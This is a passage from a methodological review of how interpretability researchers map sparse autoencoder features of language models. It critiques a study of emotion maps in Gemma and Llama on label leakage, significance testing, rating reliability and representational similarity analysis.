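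Labels also don't make separately trained maps interchangeable. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) tests whether a decoder works across recording sessions when each session has its own CEBRA map. The R² for a mouse's wheel velocity was −0.057 with labels and −0.056 without. One likely reason is that each map has its own arbitrary orientation. Researchers comparing an English map with a Chinese one, or a Gemma map with a Llama one, need to align the maps first or compare distances instead of coordinates.

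### Other ways to use labels

Supervised methods differ in how directly the labels determine positions. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions w that maximise

wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

S_B measures how far apart the category averages are, and S_W measures how much the words vary around their own category's average. When there are more features than words, a linear projection can usually put each category's training words on a single point, which makes S_W zero and the ratio S_B/S_W infinite.

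The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of S_W, which penalises directions that separate the categories only slightly. As λ grows, LDA approaches PCA of the category averages, weighted by category size. This PCA is also useful on its own. The researcher averages the feature vectors for each of the 26 emotions, finds the three directions along which the averages differ most, and projects every word onto them. If joy and excitement have similar averages, they stay close, because this method, unlike the contrastive loss, doesn't push the categories towards equal spacing.

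Even this mild use of labels needs to be checked on held-out words. In the random example above, a word shares 100 features with itself and an average of 0.61 with any other word. Suppose the labels are random too, with 290 words in each category. A word then has about 276 matches with its own category (100 with itself plus 289 × 0.61 with the other words) and 177 with any other category. It looks 56% more similar to its own category only because it was included in that category's average.

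Supervised UMAP starts from the ordinary neighbour list and weakens the links between inputs with different category labels. It does not add links between distant inputs with the same label, so words labelled with the same emotion can remain in several clumps if they were not neighbours to begin with. Weakening links can also separate groups of random inputs, because each input starts with neighbours from every group and keeps strong links only to those in its own.

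Zhang (2023), in *Supervised Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Using Contrastive Learning*, proposes using labels to define neighbours, so that any two inputs with the same label form a positive pair. CEBRA can pair inputs this way too, but Zhang's method places them on a plane instead of a sphere. Two positions at distance d have similarity 1/(1 + d²), which approaches zero as d grows. Almost any arrangement of well-separated clusters can bring a contrastive loss with this similarity close to its minimum, so the distances between clusters would be even harder to interpret than on a sphere. Zhang reports no experiments, so it is not known how the method behaves in practice.

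For a table of words, the decision-tree method of Rhodes and colleagues would be a reasonable compromise between UMAP and CEBRA, although trees can also memorise labels.

### Published maps of SAE features

Most published maps of SAE features use UMAP without labels. It is still necessary to check whether the layout makes sense, and the checks used are less strict than a comparison with human ratings.

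Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against plotting every feature at once, because many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated things. They started with a human-made list of 1,448 things, such as "panda" and "breadsticks", in 53 categories, and a list of 1,683 academic topics that a language model helped to compile. For each concept on these lists, they retrieved features of Gemma 2 2B whose automatically written explanations were similar to it, then mapped those features layer by layer.

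In early layers, features for food and electronic devices were mixed, and in deeper layers they formed clearer groups. Yan and colleagues used the categories to select and colour the points but not to position them, so the grouping is a meaningful check. However, they judged it by eye, and they acknowledge that the check depends on how accurate the explanations are. Searching for "fox", for example, returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

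Yan and colleagues also show that UMAP can distort distances, as it did for two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space. To catch such errors, they added a second view called a ball mapper. It covers the data with small overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. The connections come from the original distances, so a reader can check whether two points that look close on the UMAP map are close in the original space. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the ball mapper showed several smaller ones. A ball mapper would also work for words and would be useful alongside any flattened emotion map.

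*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) improved the distances between features instead of adding labels. It studied InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early layers researchers had already examined by hand. Many of its features detect the same shape at different angles, but count as different features under ordinary distance. Gorton trained a group crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image, then measured the similarity of two features as their highest cosine over all the rotations and reflections. A detector for upright curves therefore counted as similar to one for sideways curves.

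The UMAP map of these features had distinct clusters that largely matched the families from the earlier studies, such as curves and lines. A map from an ordinary SAE had less obvious boundaries between families. Researchers had described these families years before, so they are a more independent standard than automatic explanations. But the comparison was again visual, and the ordinary SAE's map used plain cosine similarity without the rotations, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the new training method.

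### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What are the largest differences between the words? | PCA |
| Do words group by emotion without help from labels? | UMAP or t-SNE with cosine similarity, coloured by emotion afterwards |
| Do the features contain information about the emotion categories? | A classifier tested on held-out words, with no map |
| Which emotions have similar features? | Distances between category averages, or PCA of the averages |
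| Where does a new word fall among known categories? | A label-supervised encoder such as CEBRA-Behaviour, tested on held-out words |
| Which features are related to each other? | A map of features, checked against the original distances |

CEBRA-Behaviour has the clearest advantage for placing new words when it takes many features together, rather than any single one, to identify a word as fear or joy. If a linear classifier does as well as CEBRA-Behaviour on held-out words, PCA of the category averages is probably the better map, because it has fewer settings and its distances are easier to interpret.

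## What makes an outside check independent, and how is it computed?

Tests on held-out words can't show whether the distances on a map match anything people perceive. For that, researchers need an external measure, such as human ratings of valence and arousal, and a match is only informative if the measure is independent in three ways:

1. Nobody used it to train the network or the encoder, or to choose the inputs.
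2. It came from different people or instruments than the labels did.
3. The labels do not already imply it.

In the emotion study, the labels come from Small World of Words, a project in which people see a cue word and give three words it brings to mind. Wu and colleagues labelled a word "joy" if people gave it in response to "joy", or gave "joy" in response to it. The ratings come from separate studies with a different task, and the encoder never received them. Their independence is slightly in doubt because the English ratings have been public since 2013, so the language models may have seen them in training.

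Choosing inputs by their ratings can also inflate a match. Suppose an axis of the map correlates at 0.30 with valence, and valence follows a bell curve. If a researcher keeps only the most pleasant and least pleasant sixths of the words, the correlation rises to about 0.44, even though the map hasn't changed.

### What the labels already imply

The third condition is the hardest to meet. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) contains the English ratings. Every disease on the list scored below the overall median for valence and above the overall median for arousal, so someone who knows only that a word names a disease can guess both ratings fairly well. Ratings for occupations are harder to guess. People rated "police officer" as arousing and unpleasant, "firefighter" as arousing and pleasant, and "librarian" as calm and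 pleasant. Joy and fear are more like diseases, because much of their valence can be guessed from the category.

The share of the variance in ratings that lies between category averages, written η², measures how well a word's category alone predicts its rating. Suppose a map puts all the words in a category at a single point and positions each category along one axis by its average valence. The correlation between this axis and the words' valence is η. If η² is 0.5, the correlation is 0.71, even though the map contains nothing about a word beyond its category. The 0.5 is an assumption, but anyone with the word lists and the ratings can calculate the real value.

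*Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* (Speed and Brysbaert, 2023) provides data that researchers could use to answer a similar question for Dutch. People rated more than 24,000 words for valence, arousal and six emotions. Researchers could measure how well the six emotion ratings predict the valence ratings, then test a map against the part of valence that the emotion ratings don't predict.

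### Removing what the labels imply

The simplest remedy is to correlate within categories. The researcher subtracts the category's average rating from each word's rating and its average coordinates from each word's coordinates, then correlates the remainders. Suppose the fear words have an average valence of 3, with "thrill" at 7 and "dread" at 2. Their remainders are +4 and −1. If "thrill" is also closer than "dread" to the pleasant side of the map, the map reflects a difference in valence that the label "fear" does not capture.

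A correlation near zero doesn't show that the features lack this information, because class collapse may have erased it from the map. Running the same test on the original feature vectors would help settle this.

A second remedy is to compare the map with a predictor that uses only the label. It predicts each test word's rating from the average rating of the training words in its category. The researcher then adds the map's coordinates as further predictors and checks whether the error on test words falls. If R² rises from 0.50 to 0.56, for example, the coordinates add predictive information beyond the label. The map alone does not have to outperform the label, because the label predictor is given each test word's true category, while the encoder has to infer it from the features.

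The third remedy is to hold out every word in a category, such as nostalgia, from the encoder's training, including words that also belong to another category. The researcher fits a regression from positions to ratings on the other 25 categories and uses it to predict the ratings of the nostalgia words from their positions. Repeating this for every category gives 26 predicted average ratings to compare with the real ones.

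A baseline that predicts each category's value as the average of the other 25, without using the map, has a correlation of exactly −1 with the true values, because leaving out a pleasant category lowers the average of the rest. It is therefore better to compare the map's prediction errors with this baseline's than to look for a correlation above zero.

### Why single axes mislead

Rotating a contrastive map leaves the loss unchanged but changes how strongly each axis correlates with an outside measurement. Suppose a map has three uncorrelated axes with equal variance, and valence has a correlation of 0.6 with the first and 0 with the others. If the map is rotated so that the valence direction is at equal angles to all three axes, valence has a correlation of 0.6/√3 ≈ 0.35 with each. Two reports may therefore describe the same map even if one finds that valence correlates with every axis and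 the other finds that it correlates with only one.

Taking absolute values loses even more information. Suppose valence has a correlation of 0.4 with each of two such axes, and arousal has absolute correlations of 0.4 with both. If arousal's signed correlations are 0.4 and −0.4, the two ratings point in perpendicular directions. If they are both 0.4, the ratings point in the same direction, and the map does not separate them at all.

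A regression on all the axes avoids these problems:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + b₃y₃

Here y₁ to y₃ are a word's coordinates. The researcher estimates the four b values on training words, then correlates the predicted ratings with the actual ones on test words. Ordinary regression gives the same predictions however the map is rotated or stretched, so results from different runs are comparable. Comparing the b values for valence and arousal also shows whether the two ratings follow different directions in the map.

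Arousal needs extra care because it is related to valence. Warriner and colleagues found a U-shaped relation, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant words are more arousing than neutral ones. Valence and arousal correlated at 0.27 among words with a valence above 6, and at −0.29 among words below 4. Suppose a map contains only valence, laid out as an arc on the sphere with neutral words at the top and both extremes lower down. Height on this map would correlate negatively with arousal, even though the map contains no separate information about arousal. To rule this out, a researcher can predict arousal from valence and its square, then test the map against the part of arousal that this prediction leaves unexplained.

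### Seven thousand words or 26 categories?

Wu and colleagues correlated three axes with two ratings, for two languages and two models, which makes 24 tests. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For an overall threshold of 0.001, each test needs a p-value below 0.001/24, or about 0.00004, which corresponds to a correlation 4.1 standard deviations from zero. If the words are independent, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is about 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.048 is enough with 7,178 rated English words, and 0.071 is enough with 3,319 rated Chinese words.

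On a map with collapsed categories, however, the words are not independent. Write the rating of word i in category c as m_c + d_i, where m_c is the category average and d_i is the word's deviation from it. Every word in the category has the same coordinate, a_c. The deviations add up to zero within each category, so they contribute nothing to the covariance between coordinates and ratings. The correlation over all words is then

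r = η × r_c

where r_c is the correlation between a_c and m_c across the categories, weighted by size. If 26 equally large categories sit at random positions, r_c has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2. With η² at 0.5, the standard deviation of r is 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14, as large as in a test with only 51 independent words.

The English threshold of 0.048 is about a third of this standard deviation, so about 73% of random arrangements would pass, compared with about 61% for Chinese. Unequal category sizes make the problem slightly worse. With the sizes that Wu and colleagues report for English, the standard deviation is about 0.17 and 77% would pass. Some scatter within clusters helps only a little. If a third of the variation along an axis lies within equally large categories and is unrelated to the ratings, about two thirds of random arrangements would still pass.

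With equal categories, about 16 of the 24 tests would pass by chance on average. All 24 passing would be much less likely, with a probability below one in a thousand if the tests were independent. They are not independent because several use the same ratings, but 24 passes would still be some evidence that the categories are not arranged at random. That evidence would be much weaker than the individual p-values imply.

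Regression does not solve this problem. Three random axes explain on average 3/25, or 12%, of the variance between 26 category averages. If half of all variance lies between categories, they explain 6% of the total, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Testing on held-out words does not remove this chance correlation if the words come from the same 26 categories, because the held-out words fall on the same 26 points.

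The right control for the arrangement of the categories is to shuffle the 26 average ratings between categories. The researcher gives each word its category's new average plus the word's own deviation d_i, then recalculates the correlation or regression. Repeating this 9,999 times shows how often a random assignment matches the map as well as the real one does. Unlike refits with shuffled labels, this does not require training a new map.

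| What the researcher shuffles | What stays in place | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings among all words | Nothing | Any relation between map and ratings, including one that the labels imply |
| Averages among categories | Each word's deviation from its category average | Whether the arrangement of the categories matches the ratings |
| Ratings among words in the same category | Category averages | Whether the map orders words within categories |

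Even 26 may be too many. Fear and horror probably share many words, which pull the two categories together on the map and make their average ratings more alike. Removing these words before the test, or shuffling such categories as a block, would give a more cautious result.

### Where the ratings come from

Warriner and colleagues recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated about 350 words on one quality, using a nine-point scale, and received 75 cents for roughly 14 minutes of work. Participants were told to rate how they felt while reading each word. Every list began with ten words chosen to show the full range, such as "jail" and "free" for valence. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings.

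The scale originally ran from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy, and some people seem to have read it backwards, reporting that words such as "jail" made them very happy. Warriner and colleagues reversed these people's ratings, about 9% of the total, and removed people whose ratings had almost no relation to the average.

Xu, Li and Chen (2021), in *Valence and arousal ratings for 11,310 simplified Chinese words*, used scales that were harder to misread, from −3 to +3 for valence and from 0 to 4 for arousal. They kept 2,421 of 2,949 raters. Four raters failed the check for agreement with other raters on valence and 210 failed it on arousal, which suggests that people find arousal much harder to judge consistently.

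Reliability measures how consistent average ratings are across groups of raters. In a split-half test, researchers divide the raters into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings. Xu and colleagues found correlations of 0.95 for valence and 0.74 for arousal. Averages over all the raters are more reliable because they use twice as many people, and the standard correction for this gives 0.97 and 0.85. Warriner and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.914 for valence and 0.689 for arousal.

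Reliability limits how well any map can match the ratings. Treat an observed rating X as a true value T plus unrelated noise. The reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Noise adds nothing to the covariance with a map coordinate Y, but it does increase the spread of X, so

corr(Y, X) = corr(Y, T) × √reliability

Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that even a perfect map could reach to about 0.96 for English valence and 0.83 for English arousal. For Chinese, the limits are 0.98 for valence and 0.92 for arousal. An observed correlation of 0.50 with English arousal corresponds to 0.60 with noise-free ratings. When a map matches valence better than arousal, noise in the ratings may explain part of the difference.

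The limit is lower within categories because subtracting the category averages removes real differences between words but leaves nearly all of the noise. If categories explain half of the variance in English arousal, noise makes up 0.311 of the remaining 0.5, so the within-category reliability is only 0.38 and the highest possible correlation is 0.61. Under the same assumption, the highest possible correlation for valence is 0.91. A weak within-category result for arousal is therefore hard to interpret.

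The ratings also depend on who gives them. Warriner and colleagues compared arousal ratings between men and women, younger and older people, and people with more and less education. The correlations were only 0.47 to 0.52, partly because each group had fewer raters.

Ratings also reflect word properties other than emotion. More frequent words tend to be more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.18 between valence and log frequency. An axis that followed only word frequency would therefore pass the threshold of 0.048. Researchers can check for this by adding frequency to the label-only predictor.

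The ratings cover 78% of the English words on the emotion maps but only 49% of the Chinese ones. The unrated words are probably not a random sample, because Warriner and colleagues included only the base forms of well-known words and Xu and colleagues left out single characters.

### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances, so it does not require a choice of axes. It describes a brain region or a computational model by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) divides the procedure into four steps: obtaining a vector for each stimulus, calculating the distance between every pair, comparing the distance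 matrices from the two sources, and testing the result for significance.

The two sources need to share only the stimuli. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early application in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared responses to the same images in humans and monkeys, using brain scans for the humans and recordings of single neurons for the monkeys. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* compares people's judgements of how similar objects are with brain activity. The two began to match 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

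For an emotion map, the researcher could take the average position of each of the 26 categories and record the angle between every pair in one matrix. A second matrix would hold the distances between the same categories' average ratings, with valence and arousal on a common scale. Each matrix has 325 distinct entries, and a rank correlation measures how well their orders agree. The entries are not independent, because each category appears in 25 of them, so the significance test has to shuffle the 26 category names in one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together.

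Using single words would give almost 26 million pairs in English but would not solve the problem of labels. Training places words from the same category close together on the map, and their ratings tend to be similar because they share a category. Leaving out pairs from the same category removes this effect, but the remaining pairs still involve only 26 categories.

RSA and regression can disagree because regression can detect valence along a direction in which the points hardly vary, whereas RSA gives a high score only if valence and arousal account for much of the map's overall geometry. For example, a map with all its categories equally far apart would score zero in RSA. If that map had 25 dimensions, regression could still predict its category averages perfectly, so the regression result would be meaningless without held-out categories.

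The distances can also be artefacts. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed that the usual way of estimating brain responses before calculating similarities creates false structure, especially in fMRI data. Contrastive maps have a similar risk because the distances between categories depend partly on category size and the number of dimensions.

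### Galaxy features and volunteers' classifications

Two astronomers who did not work on the emotion study have also compared SAE features with outside data, without a label-supervised map in between. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) examines two networks that process galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. The outside data come from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer questions about a galaxy's appearance, such as whether it is smooth. The data include the share of volunteers who chose each answer for each image.

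The first network was trained to predict volunteers' answers for about a million galaxies seen by other telescopes and 170,000 seen by Euclid. The second was trained to fill in images with 90% of their area hidden, without any volunteers' answers, so those answers are an independent check only on the second network. Wu and Walmsley trained an SAE on each network's activity and also applied PCA. For each SAE feature or principal component, they calculated its rank correlation with each of 46 possible answers and kept the strongest, ignoring the sign. The table gives the averages for the top 5 and top 64, with SAE features ranked by how often they are active and principal components by variance.

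| Network | Method | Leading 5 | Leading 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on volunteers' answers | PCA | 0.618 | 0.176 |
| Trained on volunteers' answers | SAE | 0.402 | 0.296 |
| Trained without answers | PCA | 0.455 | 0.434 |
| Trained without answers | SAE | 0.589 | 0.523 |

The network that never saw the answers matched them better on most of these measures, but most of its strongest matches were with answers about image problems, such as saturated stars, which matter for filling in an image because they cover many pixels. The check was independent, but the high correlations are little evidence that the features describe galaxy shapes.

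Keeping the best of 46 correlations favours high values, so Wu and Walmsley estimated what random features would score. They report 0.041 for the first network and 0.0072 for the second. Their formula, √(2 log(2c)/(n − 1)) for c answers and n images, should use natural logarithms, which give 0.062 and 0.011, but the published values match base-10 logarithms. The real features score far above either baseline, but random numbers are a weak comparison because any feature that responded to a galaxy's brightness or size would probably beat them too. PCA is a harder baseline because it uses the same network activity, and the SAE beats it for both networks over the leading 64 features.

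An external measure also covers only what people were asked about. Some SAE features responded to things outside the Galaxy Zoo questions, such as dust lanes in galaxies seen from the side. These features can score poorly even if they are accurate and useful.

### Language features and brain responses

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used brain scans as the external measure in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. For each voxel, a small unit of the brain image, the researchers averaged the three responses to each sentence. They tried to predict these averages from SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over the tokens in the sentence.

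The SAE has about 32,000 features, far more than the 200 sentences, so choosing features on all the data would have made overfitting almost certain. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into five parts. Using four parts, they selected a small set of features for each voxel, 18 on average, and fitted a regression. They tested it on the fifth part, then repeated the procedure with each of the other parts as the test set. They also adjusted the scores for how consistently each voxel responded to repetitions of the same sentence, which plays the same role as reliability in word ratings.

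The main baseline works like the label-only predictor. It uses only surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence's words are according to a language model. Every full model also includes surprisal, so any improvement must come from the other features. SAE features clearly improved predictions in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meaning, but brought no significant improvement in voxels that respond more to sentences that are hard to process. All the feature sets also outperformed a control with mismatched features.

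The selected features fit the voxels' earlier interpretation. A feature for places and scenes appeared in the models of 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, where it predicted weaker responses. A feature for emotions and relationships predicted stronger responses in 144 of them. The general pattern is more reliable than the explanation of any one voxel. When Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same. For single voxels, only about a fifth to a quarter of the features selected in either half appeared in both.

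The choice of voxels makes this result less independent. Lepori and colleagues had picked the "abstract" and "concrete" voxels by their responses to the same 200 sentences, including those later used for testing. Finding features related to abstractness there confirms an earlier interpretation but is not a new discovery about the brain. For the brain's language regions, they chose voxels with a separate experiment that compared responses to sentences and nonwords, which avoids most of this problem.

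In that analysis, SAE features added most to surprisal in the front of the temporal lobe and least in the middle frontal gyrus. Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets, one with five people reading 1,000 sentences and one with people listening to nine stories. For the stories, they held out one story at a time, so the model could not do well just by matching the topic of a story it had been trained on. Holding out a whole emotion category protects a map of words in the same way.

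## What did the emotion maps of Gemma and Llama show?

Wu and colleagues report three main results. Their three-dimensional maps correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal. SAE features predict the ratings of words left out of training. Adding some of these features to a model's internal activity changes the emotional tone of its output. The prediction result is the most secure because it was tested on held-out words and didn't depend on the maps. It shows that the features contain information about valence and arousal, but not that the maps place the emotions correctly.

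The study first appeared in June 2025 as a preprint, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. The journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a more cautious title, but its abstract makes much the same claims. In that abstract, Wu and colleagues describe the emotion features as "remarkably structured" by valence and arousal. In the preprint, they also state that the findings do not imply sentience.

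### The words

The 26 emotions follow a list by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, and range from anger and fear to nostalgia, awkwardness and empathic pain. The words for each emotion come from word associations in Small World of Words, which makes the lists broad. The list for relief, for example, could include "aspirin". Because "interest" is also what a bank charges, its list could include both "loan" and "curiosity", and training would then pull those two words together on the map.

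Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Chinese associations to make the Chinese maps, but some of the labels are loose translations. The label for entrapment, 陷阱, means a trap rather than a feeling of being stuck. The label for disgust, 厌烦, is closer to being fed up, and the one for awe, 敬重, means deep respect. If disgust has different neighbours on the English and Chinese maps, the translation could explain the difference as well as culture could.

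The word counts in the preprint are inconsistent. The 26 English lists average 289.9 words, so they can contain at most about 7,540 different words, and fewer if any word is on two lists, but the preprint reports 9,215. The Chinese lists can contain at most about 6,270 different words, but the preprint reports 6,780.

The averages are probably wrong, or they describe another version of the lists. Wu and colleagues found ratings for 7,178 of the English words, which would be 95% of 7,540. Coverage that high is unlikely, because the ratings include only base forms and lists such as those for fear and horror must overlap. The journal abstract has no word counts, and the preprint's code is available only on request.

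The table for the map has one row per word, and CEBRA needs one category for each row, but the methods section does not explain which category a word received if it was on several lists.

### The features

Wu and colleagues used Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, the versions that the models' developers had tuned to follow instructions. For each model, they took six public SAEs, two widths at each of three layers about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The maps use the SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma's layer 9 and the one with 131,072 from Llama's layer 7. The supplementary tables label the wider Gemma SAEs "32k", but the methods section gives 131,072 features. Lieberum and colleagues list no SAE with 32,000 features for this version of Gemma, so the label looks like a mistake.

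The Llama SAEs come from *Llama Scope* and were trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, before instruction tuning. *Llama Scope* found no significant loss of quality when the SAEs were applied to the instruction-tuned version, except at the last layer, which the emotion study does not use. If "Llama3-8B-IT" means that version, using SAEs trained on the base model is probably harmless.

A bigger concern is that the words used to select features activate many more features than tokens in ordinary text do. The thresholds in the Llama SAEs are set so that a token in ordinary text activates 50 features on average. For an average English emotion, the ten selection words together activate 1,868 different features of the wide SAE at layer 7. The words must therefore activate an average of at least 187 features each, and more if they share features.

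One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues combined the features of several tokens, since many words consist of more than one. They do not explain in their methods section how they obtained a single vector per word. Another is that a word on its own is an unusual input for an SAE trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The Gemma SAEs could have a similar problem, because Lieberum and colleagues trained those for the instruction-tuned models on documents wrapped in Gemma's conversation markers. Features activated by unusual inputs can still be useful for prediction, but descriptions of these features based on ordinary text may not apply.

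"Emotion space" is the preprint's name for all the features selected for any of the 26 emotions. For English at Gemma's layer 9, the ten words for an emotion activate 1,277 features on average, and the emotion space contains 8,249, half of the SAE's features. The average feature in the space therefore belongs to about four emotions.

The name "emotion space" overstates how closely the features relate to emotion, because a feature only has to activate on one of up to 260 words to qualify. A feature for nouns or for the beginning of a text would easily qualify.

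### Clusters before mapping

Wu and colleagues used three measures to test for clusters in the selected features, without CEBRA. One is the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares variation between groups with variation within them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (N − K)]

There are N words in K groups. B is the sum of the squared distances between each group's average and the overall average, with each group's distance counted once for every word in it. W is the sum of the squared distances between each word and its own group's average. Random groups score about 1. The English words at Gemma's layer 9 scored 3.70. If the test used 260 words, ten for each emotion, then 28% of the variation in their features lies between emotions, compared with about 10% for random groups of the same size.

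On the Davies–Bouldin index, lower scores mean better-separated groups. The index pairs each emotion with the one it overlaps most, adds the average distances of the two emotions' words from their group centres, and divides the sum by the distance between the centres. The score is the average of these results over all the emotions. The emotions scored 2.98, while random groups of ten from a single cloud of points would score at least about 4.2 in a space with many dimensions. By either index, the emotions differ but overlap heavily.

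The third measure is the accuracy of a linear classifier on held-out words, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The narrow SAEs have 16,384 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama, and the wide ones have 131,072.

| Model and layer | English, narrow | English, wide | Chinese, narrow | Chinese, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 | 68.0% | 52.1% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Gemma, 20 | 45.5% | 38.1% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
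| Gemma, 31 | 38.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama, 7 | 59.8% | 47.8% | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Llama, 15 | 65.7% | 60.6% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, 23 | 49.7% | 43.1% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

Three measures, two languages and 12 SAEs make 72 tests. All have a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles allow. But if the tests used only the selected words, the shuffles do not correct for that selection.

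The selection may also have favoured words with similar spelling. The ten words most similar to "fear" at an early layer could include "fearful", "fearless" and "fears", which a classifier can group by their shared stem. In Chinese, related words often share a character, which might explain why Llama's accuracy is higher in Chinese than in English. Removing words that share a stem or character with the emotion's name would be a simple way to test this.

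Accuracy falls with depth in Gemma, by almost half between layers 9 and 31 for the narrow SAE in English, but in Llama it peaks at the middle layer in every column. The results therefore do not support a general rule that emotion categories become harder to read in later layers. Accuracy is also hard to compare across layers because Wu and colleagues selected the ten words separately for each SAE. Layer 31 may score lower partly because its words are harder to classify.

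The measures also give conflicting results across layers. In Gemma's narrow English SAE, the Calinski–Harabasz index rises from 3.70 at layer 9 to 6.63 at layer 31, while accuracy falls. This can happen if a few strong features separate a handful of emotions from the others. Those features dominate the distances and raise the index, but they don't help the classifier distinguish the remaining emotions. The number of features per emotion also varies widely at layer 31, with a mean of 246 and a standard deviation of 215.

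Wider SAEs gave lower accuracy in all six English comparisons. This may be because they split broad features into specialised ones, so related words share fewer features. Adding features to a map therefore does not necessarily make it better at separating emotions.

### The maps

Wu and colleagues trained a CEBRA-Behaviour encoder for each combination of model and language, using 8,249 to 16,886 features per encoder. They correlated each of the three axes with the valence and arousal ratings of 7,178 English or 3,319 Chinese words, and concluded that valence and arousal drive the structure of the models' emotion spaces.

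The correlations do not adequately support that conclusion. The encoder may have memorised where the words belong, and no held-out words or run with shuffled labels tested for this. Part of the match follows from the category labels, and even a random arrangement of the categories would often pass the significance test.

Whether valence and arousal *drive* the structure also depends on how much of the variation they explain, which a correlation with a map axis does not measure. The map mainly keeps differences between emotions, which make up about 28% of the variation in the 260 selected words at Gemma's layer 9. Valence and arousal could therefore explain every difference between the emotion averages and still leave most of the variation in the features unexplained. To support the claim, researchers would have to measure how much of the original features' variation lies along the directions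 that predict the ratings.

In the journal abstract, Wu and colleagues also describe the geometry as robust across the two model families. Two maps can both correlate with valence and still have different shapes. For example, both might separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but anger might be next to fear on one map and next to disgust on the other. Comparing the 325 angles between categories on the Gemma map with those on the Llama map would test the claim directly, but the preprint's methods section doesn't describe this comparison. Some agreement would be likely anyway, because both encoders learned from the same word lists with the same labels.

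Both maps also use layers only a quarter of the way through the models. The classifier did much worse at Gemma's later layers, so a map of layer 31 might look quite different.

### Predicting ratings without a map

A separate test avoids most of these problems by predicting the ratings directly from the features. Wu and colleagues computed feature vectors for all 13,915 English words in the ratings by Warriner and colleagues and all 11,310 Chinese words in the ratings by Xu and colleagues. Most of these words have no particular connection to the 26 emotions.

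The predictor was LightGBM, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees. Each tree groups the words by whether certain activations exceed a threshold, then adjusts the predicted rating for each group to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. For example, one tree might lower the predicted valence of words that activate a disease feature, and a later tree might raise it again for those that also activate a feature for cures.

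With 2,000 trees and up to 31 groups per tree, the predictor can memorise much of its training data, so Wu and colleagues tested it on each fifth of the words after training it on the other four fifths. They repeated this with ten random seeds and scored each run by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

When the predictor can use every SAE feature, the test does not depend on the emotion lists, the category labels or CEBRA, so a high score cannot come from an encoder that has learned to separate categories. A high score means that a word's features carry information about how pleasant and how activating people find the word, and that this relation holds for words the predictor has not seen. The predictor could partly rely on related forms, such as "happy" in training and "happiness" in the test, so splitting the data by word family would make the test harder.

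Valence was easier to predict than arousal in both languages and both models. The noisier arousal ratings may explain part of the difference. The preprint's text describes the order of the scores but not their size. Any correlation above 0.01 was enough to pass its threshold for beating chance, so a very poor predictor could pass.

### Are the emotion features special?

Wu and colleagues compared how well three sets of features predicted the ratings: all the features, only those in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces, and only those in neither. The features in both spaces did about as well as the full set and significantly better than those in neither. The researchers took this as evidence that the word lists had picked out features related to emotion.

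The sizes of the sets follow from the preprint's counts:

| SAE | All features | In both spaces | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9, narrow | 16,384 | 5,662 | 5,850 |
| Gemma, layer 31, narrow | 16,384 | 754 | 13,449 |
| Llama, layer 7, wide | 131,072 | 6,991 | 108,070 |
| Llama, layer 23, wide | 131,072 | 1,690 | 120,209 |

The number of features does not explain the result, because the losing set is the larger one in all four rows. How often the features activate might explain it. A feature is in both spaces if it activates on at least one of up to 260 selected words in each language, English and Chinese. A feature that activates on a random 1% of words in each language has an 86% chance of being in both spaces and a 0.5% chance of being in neither. For a feature that activates on 0.1% of words, the chances are 5% and 59%.

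Many features in neither space therefore rarely activate on single words. A feature that is zero for almost every rated word cannot help much in predicting ratings, whatever it represents. Features in both spaces could predict ratings better just because they are active more often.

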